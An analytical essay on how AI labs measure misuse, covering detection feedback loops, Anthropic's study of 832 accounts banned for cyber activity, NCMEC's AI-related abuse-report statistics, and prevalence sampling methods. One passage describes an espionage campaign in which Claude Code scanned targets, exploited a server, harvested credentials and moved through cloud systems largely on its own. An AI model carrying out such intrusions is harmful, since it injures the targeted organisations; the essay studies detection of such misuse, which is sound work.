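A lab would also face a problem that the urn model leaves out. The police in the model know how often they visit each region because they set the probabilities themselves, but a lab does not know the equivalent figure, which is its coverage of each kind of misuse. It can count reviewers' hours, but an hour spent on phishing may uncover a much larger share of the cases than an hour spent on a scam that develops over weeks. Dividing the number of cases found by hours would then still favor phishing.

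### Detectors that run at the same time

The runaway result depends on the officer being unable to visit both regions on the same day. If the officer could visit both every day, region B's share of the balls in the urn would eventually reach the correct 52.4%, whatever the urn contained at the start. Misuse detectors don't have the same constraint. Anthropic, for example, runs several classifiers at once, so it can look for phishing and malware at the same time.

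Harms still compete for resources when reviewing them takes a lot of computing power or staff time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that read a written policy and reason about whether a text breaks it. In some of OpenAI's launches, an internal tool of this kind took up to 16% of total computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select which text the slower tool reviews, so a conversation they don't flag doesn't get the closer review. Human reviewers, labelers and investigators are also scarce, and the time they spend on one harm isn't available for others.

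Diminishing returns should also slow the loop. In the urn model, the thousandth patrol of a region is as productive as the first, but a lab that already catches 95% of phishing can't find many more cases by looking harder for it. A manager who wanted more discoveries would eventually look for other kinds of misuse.

A simulation suggests that neither multiple patrols nor diminishing returns is enough to stop the loop. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 or 400 officers distributed across Baltimore for 300 days, using the city's real crime records. Each officer in a neighborhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, so two officers would catch 75% and three 87.5%. In half of the eight settings, the police also learned of crimes through residents' reports.

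Under PredPol, the match between patrols and crime became more uneven across neighborhoods in all eight settings. Under a simpler method, which sent officers wherever the past month's crimes had clustered, it became more uneven in six. When the simpler method used a year or more of data, the match became more uneven in only three, which suggests that a lab could weaken the feedback loop by planning from a longer record.

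The imbalance sometimes shrank when crime patterns shifted and then grew again, unlike in the urn, where it grows steadily. Its direction was also hard to predict. With all crime records, PredPol mostly drifted toward White neighborhoods, but with records of aggravated assault it drifted toward Black ones. A lab that knew it had such a loop would not know from that alone which harms it was neglecting.

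Neither model includes the possibility that patrols reduce crime. If bans deterred phishers, the phishing count would fall, and the lab would shift some effort to other harms without anyone correcting the records. But the count would also fall if the phishers switched to an open-weight model, and the lab might then reduce its effort on a harm that was still growing.

### Categories chosen before any case

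The analogy also holds only if a lab draws its categories from its case records. For the most dangerous harms, labs often choose the category first and then build a detector for it, because experts or lawmakers have warned them of a threat or their own tests have pointed to one.

Anthropic's nuclear weapons classifier is a clear example. Staff at the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year testing Claude models, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts, so it did not need any real cases. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. When Anthropic described what the classifier had caught in actual use, its example was a group of its own testers, who did not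 know the classifier was running.

If a detector like this examined a large share of traffic and found no real attempts, that would be some evidence that attempts are rare.

Labs have also developed detection without starting from flagged cases. Before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found in testing that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, and it developed new detection methods before the launch. OpenAI's early moderation team had too few examples of self-harm, so it asked GPT-3 to write some and used them to train the first version of its detector. With a model that reads a written policy, a lab can even add a category by describing it.

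The law now also sets part of the list. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with the code and with a California law.

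All of this is a strong objection to the idea that a lab only recognizes the harms it has already caught, but it applies best to catastrophic harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks from advanced models, gives priority to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, new because of AI, and either sudden or impossible to undo. These are sensible criteria for deciding which disasters to prepare for, but pressuring a relative over a will would fail at least one of them, since people did it long before chatbots. Labs need some other process to recognize everyday harms.

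Experts can also share a blind spot. More than 30 child-safety specialists helped develop the KORA benchmark, which still lacks a category for a child who reveals that someone else is hurting them. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* also tested six consumer chatbots with five invented disclosures. When a child described a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret, all six recognized the harm and refused. When the child mentioned their own injury in passing while asking for homework help, none did as well. None of the 30 responses included the kind of open follow-up question that child interviewers recommend. Five prompts are too few to show how often chatbots fail real children, but the results are consistent with the idea that models respond best to situations like those that safety systems already screen for.

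Expert lists seem to get the broad areas right. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to build a taxonomy from 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, without showing the model any existing list. The taxonomy covered the established risks, but it also contained more specific harms that expert frameworks had overlooked, including several distinct kinds of privacy violation. So a harm that a lab misses is more likely to be a particular form of conduct within a familiar area than a new area. Such gaps still matter because detectors look for particular conduct.

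### Which results carry over to labs

The result about zero effort carries over best because it does not depend on competition between categories, the speed of the loop or how a lab divides its staff. If a lab does not look for a harm and nobody outside reports it, the lab's case records will never provide a reason to start looking. A threat model or an expert can break the loop, but only if somebody thinks of the harm.

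The winner-takes-all result probably does not carry over to AI labs, because parallel detectors, diminishing returns and legal duties all prevent one harm from taking up a lab's entire effort.

Detection plausibly still depends on early counts, but more weakly. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from a written policy. A harm with a long case history can therefore get a better detector than one with only a definition, and the better detector will find more cases. Synthetic examples narrow this gap, though Markov and colleagues found that adding a lot of noisy synthetic text to an already large dataset made their detector worse.

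Labs may be more exposed than the police in one respect. Vendors of policing software told critics that their products learn from victims' reports, which do not depend on patrols. In a Pittsburgh trial, officers made only four arrests during 20,000 hotspot patrols, so what they discovered could hardly have influenced the data. A lab's misuse records come largely from its own detectors, so it is closer to the top of the table of weights, where the error is largest.

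Evidence from real deployments is thin even in policing. A randomized trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018, found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. But Semsar and colleagues note that the trial did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated with long use. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) found that studies of feedback loops, including the one by Ensign and colleagues, had used data mainly to check theories, and it called for records of every round of a loop. For a lab, this would mean recording what its detectors looked for, what they found and what staff changed as a result, over several revisions of the taxonomy.

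*Beyond Ads* (2021) considers the same danger in government inspections. It suggests that a simple sign of a feedback loop is inspectors repeatedly visiting one facility at the expense of another that pollutes more often. At a lab, the equivalent would be reviewers repeatedly working on one harm while a more common one gets less attention. To check for this, the lab would need a separate estimate of how common each harm is.

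## Two datasets shaped by what was being detected

Without a separate estimate of how common a harm is, a lab can't easily tell whether a rising count reflects more misuse or better detection. Two published datasets show this difficulty. In Anthropic's study of accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity, the share of riskier users rose sharply within a year. Better detection could explain that rise, though nobody has shown that it does. An American count of AI-related reports of child sexual abuse material grew more than 300-fold in two years, mostly because one company scanned its training data.

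### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's threat investigators had found them. The study is more systematic than Anthropic's threat reports, which present selected cases, but it leaves out accounts banned for cyber misuse that lacked enough detail to map onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. The catalog groups techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage.

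The researchers summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to the catalog. They recorded 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Developing malware was the most common use, with 560 accounts. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network).

An account therefore entered the dataset only if Anthropic caught it and it left enough detail. These conditions could have raised the median of 16 techniques per account, because an account that Anthropic closed after a few messages would have shown fewer and was probably less likely to qualify. The researchers also conclude that attackers use models more in the early stages of an attack than in the later ones, but the dataset could look much the same if detectors were worse at recognizing the later stages. Those stages may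 be harder to recognize because many of the commands for moving around a network are ones its administrator would also use, while malware often looks malicious by itself.

Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components:

| Component | Maximum points | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill as graded by Claude, efforts to avoid detection, threat intelligence |
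| Vulnerability | 35 | How much the model could help with the harm, and the interface used |
| Impact | 30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' assessment of actual or possible consequences |

Because the formula adds the components instead of multiplying them, an account can score highly without any known victim. The score measures how concerning a case is, and Guru and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

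The formula gives the most interface points to the API and coding tools such as Claude Code, yet they found that accounts using only the chat interface had much the same risk profile as the others. The chat accounts presumably scored higher on other components. They may have been as dangerous, or Anthropic may have caught chat users mainly when their intentions were unusually obvious.

The main result is that the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The researchers conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their activity is becoming riskier, but they acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the increase.

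### How far detection could explain the trend

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference of 22.6 percentage points. If each half of the year supplied about half of the accounts, the sampling error would be about 7 points either way.

A more serious possibility is that Anthropic began catching a different mix of accounts. Suppose 1,000 higher-risk and 2,000 lower-risk attackers use Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, the study captures 10% of each group, or 100 and 200 accounts, so 33% of the dataset is higher-risk. In the second half, it still captures 10% of the lower-risk group but 25% of the higher-risk group. The dataset now has 250 higher-risk and 200 lower-risk accounts, so the higher-risk share has risen to 56% even though the attackers haven't changed.

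The same calculation works for any starting population. Let *q* be the true share of higher-risk attackers, and let *r* be their chance of entering the dataset divided by the chance for lower-risk attackers. Then

odds of higher risk in the dataset = *r* × *q* / (1 − *q*).

The observed odds of an attacker being higher-risk rose from 0.504 (0.335/0.665) in the first half to 1.278 (0.561/0.439) in the second, a factor of 2.54. If higher-risk attackers became about 2.5 times likelier to enter the dataset relative to lower-risk ones, that alone would produce the whole shift, with no change in *q*.

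A smaller change in detection would explain part of the increase. The next table assumes that the two groups were equally likely to enter the dataset in the first half, which would make the true share in that half 33.5%.

| Growth in *r* between the halves | True higher-risk share in the second half |
|---|---|
| None | 56.1% |
| 1.5-fold | 46.0% |
| 2-fold | 39.0% |
| 2.54-fold | 33.5% |
| 3-fold | 29.9% |

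With a threefold change, the attackers would actually have become less dangerous on average while the data showed the opposite.

The ratio can also grow because the study captures fewer lower-risk accounts. A 61% drop in the chance that a lower-risk account enters the dataset would have the same effect on the ratio as a 2.54-fold rise in that chance for higher-risk accounts. If 61% of the lower-risk attackers had moved to open-weight models, the remaining users would be riskier on average without any new dangerous attackers arriving. The percentages alone therefore don't show that the number of attackers is growing.

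A 2.5-fold change within a year is large but plausible. Anthropic added a policy section on attacks against computers and networks in August 2025, near the middle of the study period. In November 2025 it reported an espionage campaign in which Claude did much of the work, and investigators who had studied that case would have known better what to look for. But models also became more capable over the year, so a real shift toward more dangerous use is equally plausible.

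The scores may have drifted too. Part of the impact component comes from Anthropic's classifiers, so an updated classifier could raise an account's score even if the user's behavior was the same, unless the researchers scored every account with the same version. The boundary between low and medium risk lies near the middle of the distribution, where a small shift in scores moves the most accounts across it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), adding about six points to every account would produce the entire increase. A more capable model could also raise vulnerability scores, which would reflect a real increase in danger, but one that came from the model instead of its users.

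Guru and colleagues cite what the accounts were doing as evidence that the change was real. Attempts to list the user accounts on a system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12%. This fits a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out. But it is weak independent evidence because it comes from the same accounts. A detector that had become better at recognizing activity inside a network would produce the same pattern.

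Anthropic could separate the two explanations by running an unchanged detector on traffic from both periods. If the higher-risk share rose just as much among the accounts that detector found, better detection could not explain the rise. This is hard to do afterward because much of the unflagged traffic has been deleted. But whenever Anthropic replaces a detector, it could run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a few months. If the new one found twice as many higher-risk accounts and the same number of lower-risk ones, analysts would know that *r* had doubled.

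Records of how Anthropic found each account would also help explain why the higher-risk share rose. If the share rose equally among accounts that outside organizations had reported, changes to Anthropic's detectors would be a less likely cause. The company could also publish the number of accounts at each risk level in each half, and the number it left out for lack of detail. Readers could then easily tell whether the number of higher-risk accounts rose or the number of lower-risk accounts fell.

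### What Anthropic did with the findings

Anthropic has used the study to update its classifiers to catch the highest-risk attackers. It is also expanding the classifiers and its activation probes (detectors that read a model's internal activity) to cover techniques associated with high scores. Lateral movement was the strongest sign of a high score, so looking harder for it makes sense.

But this also means that past discoveries guide the search for new ones, as in the urn model. A repeat of the study next year would probably find more lateral movement and higher scores, even if attackers behaved as before. Anthropic would have less reason to look for techniques that few of the banned accounts used, such as escaping from the software containers that isolate programs on a server.

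The same accounts provide good evidence that the loop isn't closed. The group behind the espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100, but it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The group stood out for how it combined them. It connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools, and the model then scanned targets, exploited a vulnerable server, collected credentials and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. The model decided many of these steps without waiting for instructions, while people set the strategy and directed the final theft of data.

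ATT&CK had no category for this kind of autonomous orchestration. All 13,873 actions matched an existing entry, so an analyst who checked only for actions that didn't fit would have judged the catalog complete. Guru and colleagues saw the gap when they compared the group's list of techniques with what the group had done. Anthropic is now developing detection signals for such behavior and has discussed changes to the catalog with MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release added techniques that involve AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

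Close study of flagged cases can therefore expose a gap in a taxonomy. But the espionage campaign was a new form of computer intrusion, a harm for which Anthropic already had detectors and specialist investigators. Even close study of these 832 accounts would not have revealed a harm such as pressure over wills.

### One checkbox for several harms

The second dataset belongs to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose CyberTipline receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, an account Amazon created to report material it found while scanning data for its AI projects.

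The form that companies use to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to NCMEC had a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI". The technical documentation defined the label as content believed to be AI-generated. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC staff and companies about these reports, explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies ticked the box for very different reasons. A company might tick it because a user had created an abusive image with AI, typed a request for one, or uploaded a known image along with a prompt. It might also tick it after finding an old photograph of a real victim in its training data. A company could explain its reason in a free-text field but was not required to.

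These harms need different remedies. A company that finds abusive photographs in its training data needs to filter the data, while a company whose users create new images needs to block the prompts and outputs. Both companies appear to have the same problem in a count based on one checkbox.

Amazon's reports came from hash matching of web content against known abuse images. Matching systems can accept near matches to detect images that someone has cropped or compressed, but looser matching also flags more harmless files. Amazon chose what it called an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and apparently sent the results to NCMEC before anyone had reviewed them.

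### How the misreading began and ended

The Star's *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), a reprint of a July 2025 New York Times article, described a "new flood" of AI-created material. The Times gave NCMEC's figure of 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and treated the reports as a count of AI-made material. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, NCMEC called the numbers an "alarming increase" and a "wake-up call". The press release for a US Senate bill on AI and abuse material then cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

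The misreading lasted about six months, until Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (January 29, 2026) reported that the material came from data Amazon had gathered to improve its models. The full article, which also appeared as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, included Amazon's statement that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 therefore involved no AI-generated images.

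Even after this correction, most readers of the new headlines would have wrongly concluded that Amazon's training data contained hundreds of thousands of real abuse images. Amazon had told Bloomberg that its threshold produced a high percentage of false positives, but the scale became public only later, in an April reply to Senator Chuck Grassley. Amazon (2026) disclosed that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 reports from the scan and confirmed 4,376 of them. The other 99.6% were wrong, and Amazon retracted them.

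Comparing the training data with Amazon's photo storage service shows how misleading the unreviewed figure was. Amazon Photos, where people check the matches, reported 21,437 images in 2025. Before the review, the training data seemed to contain about 50 times as much abuse material as customers' photos did, but the reviewed figure was about a fifth of the Amazon Photos figure.

Most of the flags were wrong, even though the matching software wrongly flagged only a small share of the items it scanned. Amazon scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged no more than about one in 1,800. Real abuse images were so rare in the data that even this low rate produced 250 wrong flags for every correct one.

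Both organizations could have acted earlier to prevent the confusion. The Amazon AI Services account filed 30,759 reports in 2024, or about 84 a day, and more than 2,000 a day in early 2025. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon as saying it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack enough information to act on. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned about the false positives only a week before her letter, and that Amazon's reports had contained neither the files nor their hashes. NCMEC was also redesigning its reporting system to allow more detail, but it pointed out that companies would still decide how much to provide.

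### The reports that did not come from Amazon

NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the other reports for 2025:

| Type of report | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abusive file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
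| Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chat | 3,000 |
| Too little information to classify | 133,000 |

These add up to about 330,000, fewer than the 400,000 that the rounded totals imply. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports about people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made abuse material, which matches the sum of the second, third and fourth rows. That is about an eighth of the headline figure, and reports that clearly describe someone generating or possessing such material make up less than 1%.

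Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material and that reports of it were very low in volume. She relied partly on an NCMEC official who had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". The later breakdown makes her conclusion look too strong. Without Amazon, there were roughly 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025, about six times the 2024 total of 67,000 for all companies. Growth outside Amazon may have been even larger, because Amazon was already scanning training data in 2024. If it marked every report from its AI account that year as AI-related, it supplied nearly half of the 67,000.

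Part of this remaining growth may also come from detection. A company can find many of the cases in the largest row by comparing uploaded files with a database of known images, so that row's count will rise whenever another AI service starts making this comparison. The 133,000 unclassifiable reports could affect the results in either direction.

Counts of individual files avoid some of these problems. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff labeled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000 as such. Companies were therefore failing to label most of the AI-generated files they sent, even as the checkbox drew in a million reports with no AI-generated images. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 15,036 AI-generated images and videos that its analysts assessed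 as abuse material in 2024 and 2025. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified victims. The harm is real and serious, but none of these figures measures how common it is.

### When scanning begins or expands

The imaginary lab with no detector for pressure over wills found no cases and could have concluded that the harm didn't exist. Amazon's scanning produced about 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025, and the public made the opposite mistake by treating them as cases of a harm the scan didn't check for. Both counts depended mainly on how much scanning took place.

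Changes in the law can have a similar effect. Reports to NCMEC of online enticement rose by 158% in 2025, and reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323%, after a 2024 law, the REPORT Act, required companies to report both. NCMEC attributes part of the increases to the law and considers the new trafficking figures more realistic than the old ones. The higher count probably corrects an earlier undercount, whereas Amazon's created an overcount. The two kinds of increase look the same on a chart, so telling them apart requires information about how the reports arose.

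A lab that starts looking for a new kind of misuse should therefore expect its first counts to jump. For readers to interpret those counts, the lab would need to publish how much traffic it scanned, when it changed the detector or threshold, and how many flags reviewers confirmed. For Amazon's training data, reviewers confirmed at most about two cases per million items scanned, again assuming at least two billion items. That rate covers only images already in the database, so it misses newly made ones. But unlike the raw number of reports, it wouldn't rise just because Amazon scanned more data.

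## Estimating missed cases from random samples

A lab can estimate how common a harm is, including cases its detectors missed, by drawing conversations at random and having people or a model label every one. Because selection doesn't depend on whether a detector flagged the conversation, missed cases appear in the sample in about the same proportion as in the traffic.

In the imaginary week, the detector flagged 60 of the 100 phishing cases. A random sample of 1,000 of that week's 10,000 conversations would contain about ten phishing cases, and the detector would have flagged about six of them. The lab could then estimate a prevalence of 1% and a coverage of 60%.

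Random sampling works only if the lab can draw from all its traffic. It cannot sample text it has not kept, and its reviewers may not be allowed to read some of the text it has. A model could label that text without anyone reading it, if the customer's contract allowed this. Some prevalence estimates for chatbots exist, including OpenAI's for mental-health emergencies, but they cover few of the harms in a lab's taxonomy.

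### How many conversations a lab would have to read

Random sampling takes a lot of review time when a harm is rare. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 will contain about ten cases. A reviewer who spent a minute on each conversation would need most of a working year to find them.

An estimate based on ten cases is also imprecise. The 95% interval runs from roughly 5 to 18 cases, so the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 10,000. If the next year's sample contained 20 cases, the harm might have doubled, but two samples from unchanged traffic would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. To estimate the rate to within 10%, the lab would need nearly 400 cases, which would take almost four million conversations.

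A harm can be present even if a random sample contains no cases of it. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random conversations include no case is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as an upper bound. A lab that found nothing in 100,000 conversations could rule out rates above about 3 in 100,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate at that bound would mean 3,000 cases a day.

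The method therefore suits fairly common harms, such as everyday fraud. Even one case of help with a nerve agent in 100 million conversations would matter, and no lab could label enough random conversations to measure a rate that low.

### Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily

A lab can label fewer conversations if it uses its detector's scores to choose them and then corrects its estimate for that choice. Suppose 10 million conversations include 1,000 cases of a harm. The 100,000 conversations with the highest scores contain 600 of the cases, and the other 9.9 million contain 400. The lab labels 10,000 conversations from each group.

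The high-scoring sample will contain about 60 cases. Each labeled conversation in it represents ten, so the estimate for that group is about 600. Each labeled conversation in the low-scoring group represents 990. Ensign and colleagues proposed the same inverse weighting for police patrols, but here the lab knows the exact chances of selection because it sets them.

The estimate is correct on average, but an estimate from a single sample can be far off. The low-scoring sample will contain 0.4 cases on average, and about two times in three it will contain none. The lab would then estimate a total of about 600 cases, and its detector would appear to have given every case a high score. If the sample included one case, the estimate would jump to about 1,590. Even when the sample contains none, the 3/*n* bound allows for nearly 3,000 cases in the low-scoring group.

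The lab can make the estimate more stable by labeling more of the low-scoring conversations, but this cancels much of the reduction in labeling. The table shows how many labels the lab would need, compared with a simple random sample of equal precision, if it divided them between the groups as efficiently as possible.

| Share of cases in the high-scoring group | Labels needed, relative to a simple random sample |
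|---|---|
| 95% | 10% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 20% | 87% |

Sampling by score saves the most labeling on harms the detector already recognizes well. For a harm it mostly misses, the lab has to label nearly as much as it would without the scores.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. It estimates the share of views that go to policy-violating content. The system adds a small constant to each item's risk score and selects items with probability proportional to that sum multiplied by their number of views, so even an item that scores close to zero has some chance of selection. New items without a score can receive the day's median score.

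In production, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. In a simulation, using the unmodified score made the 95% interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Relying on the score too heavily, by raising it to the fourth power, made violations a fifth of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

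The researchers also made the simulated scores less accurate. The estimates stayed correct on average, but the intervals widened by 27% to 63%. This is reassuring about a detector that gradually goes out of date. But the simulation did not include the case that would concern a lab most, a form of misuse that scores no higher than harmless text. Violations in the simulation scored about 0.8 on average, compared with 0.2 for other items, and still averaged 0.5 in the worst case.

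### Correcting for labelers' mistakes

A random sample removes the dependence on the detector, but the estimate still depends on whoever labels the conversations. The flag rate, here the share of the sample that the labeler marks as harmful, depends on prevalence and on the labeler's own sensitivity and specificity, just as a detector's flags do. Solving that relation for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

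Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. Suppose a labeler marks 0.5% of the sample as misuse and has a sensitivity of 60%.

| Labeler's specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.83% |
| 99.9% | 0.67% |
| 99.8% | 0.50% |
| 99.5% | 0% |

With a specificity of 99.8%, about 0.2% of the sample consists of harmless conversations that the labeler wrongly flagged. The other flagged conversations, 0.3% of the sample, are real cases, and because the labeler finds only 60% of those, the prevalence is about 0.5%. With a specificity of 99.5%, false positives alone would account for all the flags. An error of 0.3 percentage points in specificity can therefore lower the estimate from 0.5% to zero. Sensitivity has a smaller effect. Raising it from 60% to 80% while specificity stays at 99.8% lowers the estimate only to 0.38%.

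A lab therefore needs a very precise estimate of the specificity, which requires checking many conversations. If experts reviewed 1,000 harmless conversations and found that the labeler had wrongly marked two, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 99.3% to 99.98%, and the prevalence anywhere from zero to about 0.8%. With 40 wrong marks in 20,000 harmless conversations, the range for prevalence would narrow to 0.38% to 0.60%, before allowing for other sources of error.

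Experts can often save time by rechecking only the conversations that the labeler marked. If the labeler marked 0.5% of a sample of 100,000, they would have 500 to read. Rechecking removes most of the wrong marks but does not recover the cases that the labeler missed, so the lab still needs to estimate the labeler's sensitivity.

Pinterest labels content with large language models, which cut labeling costs by more than 90%. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views involve a violation and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags will be wrong. They therefore write the model's instructions mainly to avoid false positives. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected prevalence, and corrects it when the false positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured prevalence. Human reviewers also check a random part of each day's sample, because error rates from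 a hand-picked test set may not hold for real content.

### AI-written text on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied a different problem, the spread of AI-written text online, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They found that error rates differed widely between test sets and real pages. They drew a random sample of 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and August 2026, sampling well-connected sites more heavily and reweighting the results. They classified each page with their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram.

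The researchers measured wrong flags on web pages from before 2022, when very little text on the web came from language models. They had set the detector to flag 1% of human-written text in test collections, but it flagged 4.5% of the old pages in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. These flags appear to have been errors, since Pangram's stronger commercial detector checked 1,593 of the flagged pages and flagged none of them.

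Sensitivity was harder to establish because the open detector's developers had trained it on material from one of the English test collections. The detector caught 89.9% of fully AI-generated text across all the English collections, but only 72.5% when that one was excluded. Using the higher figure would have made the estimated prevalence about 20% too low. A lab that tests a misuse detector on cases like those it was trained on will likewise underestimate how much misuse the detector misses.

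For all other languages together, sensitivity was only 36.3%. Differences this large can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose the detector flagged 10% of English pages and 10% of other pages, and wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written pages in each group. The correction would put the true shares at about 13% for English and 25% for the other languages. A lab that assumed its English sensitivity applied everywhere would underestimate misuse in languages where its detector is less sensitive.

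Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimate was that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. When the researchers varied their assumptions about how the detectors' accuracy had shifted since 2022, the English figure barely changed, while the non-English figure ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%. Assuming no shift raised the overall estimate to 27.7%, but that model fit the data much worse.

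As with Anthropic's banned accounts, the data cannot fully distinguish a real rise from a change in detector performance. The web researchers had old pages that were almost free of AI text. A lab has no comparable archive of conversations known to be free of phishing, so it must measure specificity by having people check harmless conversations one at a time.

### Two figures for Facebook's hate speech

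Facebook has for years published estimates from random samples, alongside a more flattering statistic based on the posts it removes. In late 2020, Kantor's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* reported that the company's software had detected about 95% of the hate speech that Facebook removed, before any user reported it, up from 23.6% three years earlier. Facebook's parent company, now named Meta, calls this percentage the proactive rate.

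In October 2021, The Wall Street Journal described leaked internal Facebook documents that gave a very different impression. According to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carried the opening of the Journal's report, employees estimated in March 2021 that automated systems removed posts responsible for 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech. A senior engineer had put the figure at 2% in 2019.

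Ranking Digital Rights (2021), which assesses technology companies' policies, presented the two figures as a contrast between what Facebook said and what its documents proved. But it misstated Facebook's claim by describing the 95% as the share of identified hate speech that the company proactively removed. The 95% was the share of removed posts that Facebook had found first, whereas the internal estimate covers all hate speech, including posts that nobody found.

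Both figures can be correct. Suppose a platform has 10,000 hateful posts, each with the same number of views, and then makes reporting harder for users.

| | At first | After reporting becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that software finds and removes | 380 | 380 |
| Posts removed after a user's report | 20 | 5 |
| Posts left up | 9,600 | 9,615 |
| Proactive rate | 95% | 98.7% |
| Share of all hateful posts removed by software | 3.8% | 3.8% |

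The proactive rate improves even though the software has not changed and more hate speech stays up. Something similar apparently happened at Facebook. The documents show that the company cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its software look more successful than it was.

Meta's *Proactive rate* acknowledges that this metric leaves out violations the company never detected and might fall if user reporting improves. Changes in counting also affect the rate. In 2023, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, the company stopped treating every comment under a reported post as reported, and the rate rose for several kinds of violation.

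An AI lab could calculate the same statistic for its banned accounts, as the share found by its own detectors. A high share might mean that the detectors were excellent, or only that victims and other outsiders rarely reported misuse.

### Facebook's prevalence metric and Meta's reply

Meta prefers to be judged on prevalence, the share of content views that involve content breaking its rules. Facebook (2019) explained that it estimates this share by labeling a sample of views. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view. The sample includes content that neither software nor users flagged, so prevalence avoids the main weakness of the proactive rate. For hate speech, reviewers in different regions label the samples in many languages. Kantor reported the first estimate of hate speech prevalence, 0.10% to 0.11% of views in the third quarter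 of 2020.

Weighting by views makes sense for posts, which do more harm when more people see them. It would suit chatbots less well, because usually only one person sees a conversation, however much harm it leads to. A lab would have to count conversations or users and assess severity separately.

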